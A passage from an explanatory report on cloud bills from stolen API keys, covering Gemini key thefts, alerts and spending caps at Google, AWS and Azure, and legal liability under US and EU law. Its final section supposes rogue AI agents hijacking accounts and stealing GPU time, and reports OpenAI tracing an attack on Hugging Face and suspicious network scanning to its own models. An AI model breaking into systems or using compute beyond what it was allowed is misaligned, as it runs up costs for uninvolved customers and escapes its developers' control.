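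Providers also choose the default settings. *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* describes a Gemini key that Google had created without any limit on how fast a program could use it, and that the developer's software then put in a public web page. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* is a complaint from the owner of a small Brazilian tyre shop with a $14,000 bill, who says a Google tool had extended an existing key to Gemini without clear consent. Since June 2026, Gemini has rejected unrestricted keys. Google could make that change for every customer at once, while each customer would have had to discover the problem themselves.

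A provider that collects the full bill for a theft has little financial reason to prevent the next one, apart from bad publicity and the risk that some victims can't pay. Credit card companies, by contrast, have a strong reason to block suspicious payments, because US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The tyre shop's owner disputed the charges with his bank, but this may not help, because he had presumably given Google permission to charge the card.

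### Alerts and spending caps

Most of the available controls warn the customer but don't stop the spending. Since August 2026, AWS has automatically sent alerts about unusual spending on other companies' models sold through Bedrock (AWS, 2026). But AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs* warns that "alerts alone do not stop spend", and a customer who wants a hard limit on Bedrock spending has to add an enforcement step.

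Alerts can also arrive too late. The tyre shop's alert came two hours after the attack, and the billing data took ten hours to appear. dev.ua lists a bill of €54,000 that built up in 13 hours. That customer had set an alert at €80, but it arrived hours late, and charges had reached about €28,000 by the time anyone reacted. The rest appeared later because of reporting delays.

Google introduced caps on Gemini spending in 2026. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports that the caps took effect about ten minutes after spending reached the limit, and that customers had to pay for anything used in the meantime. At the July theft's rate of about $155 a minute, a ten-minute delay would have cost the customer about $1,550 beyond any cap they had set.

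A broader version was generally available by November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that the customer has to set a separate cap for each service in each project. Only four services are eligible, including two that sell AI models. Ordinary cloud servers aren't eligible, so these caps wouldn't stop a thief from starting hundreds of them to mine cryptocurrency or run his own model.

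A customer who removes the cap to restore a service has no cap until the next month unless they set a higher one. A thief who still has the key can then keep stealing computing power.

AWS has a spending limit that covers servers and databases. It pauses whatever is costing the most and keeps the customer's data, though storage charges continue. New free accounts on Azure have a spending limit by default, but pay-as-you-go customers can't set one, according to Microsoft's *Azure spending limit*. The default limit therefore covers the accounts where Microsoft would bear the loss, while most other customers have to rely on alerts.

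Default spending caps would protect customers who never change their settings. If Google had capped the Mexican team's account at five times its normal $180 a month, the thief, who spent about $1,715 an hour on average, would have reached the $900 cap in about half an hour. Even if the cutoff had taken another ten minutes, the bill would have been roughly $1,200 instead of $82,314.

The main objection to a cap is that it stops legitimate use as well as theft. An online shop could lose sales on its busiest day of the year because its AI assistant stopped working, and an interruption at a hospital could harm patients. An attacker could also shut down a company's service deliberately by using a stolen key to exhaust its budget. Google Cloud suggests starting with caps on test and development systems, where an interruption does less harm.

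These objections are strongest for large companies with critical services and much weaker for new or small accounts. A reasonable default would be to cap accounts with low regular spending at several times their usual bill. Customers could raise or remove the cap after a second proof of identity, so a thief with only an API key couldn't remove it.

### When the thief is an AI agent

An AI agent that stole computing power would leave the same kind of bill as cryptojacking does, and under terms like Amazon's the customer would be responsible for it. AWS also requires customers to defend it against other people's claims over activity on their accounts, so if an agent used a hijacked account to attack other companies, AWS could ask the account's owner to cover its legal costs.

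Suppose rogue agents held 1,000 stolen H200 processors for a year. At $3.50 an hour, the bill would be

1,000 × 8,760 hours × $3.50 = $30.7 million

At the benchmark average used earlier, this hardware would run about 1,400 agents. If the agents took equal numbers of processors from 100 customers, each customer's bill would rise by about $25,600 a month. A large AI company might overlook that for some time, but a small business would almost certainly notice. If all the processors had been idle, their electricity would have cost about $876,000, so the real loss could be between that and the full bill.

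Victims couldn't sue the agent, because the law doesn't treat software as a person who can owe money. They would have to find a person or company responsible for it. In July 2026 OpenAI's investigators traced the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's own models. But if an agent ran on open weights, a victim might identify the model without learning who had started the agent.

Even a developer that victims can identify may not have to pay. The main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, usually lets victims sue only if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year. But it targets people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and it excludes civil claims over negligently designed software. A developer that didn't know its agent was breaking in would therefore have a strong defence.

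A victim could instead sue for negligence, arguing that the developer failed to take reasonable care. In OpenAI's case, staff traced suspicious network scanning to the test in June and restarted the tests in July, so a claimant could argue that they should have expected more trouble. But many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as a cloud bill.

A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers and users of AI from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove that the developer was at fault and that the fault caused the loss.

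The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims don't have to prove negligence, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. However, the directive only compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so a company can't use it to recover the cost of a cloud bill. The European Commission proposed a law to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

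The developer of an open-weight model would be even harder to hold liable. Someone else would have chosen to run the model, and might have retrained it to remove its safeguards, so the developer could argue that this person caused the loss. If nobody could find that person, the customer would have to pay unless the cloud provider agreed to waive the bill.
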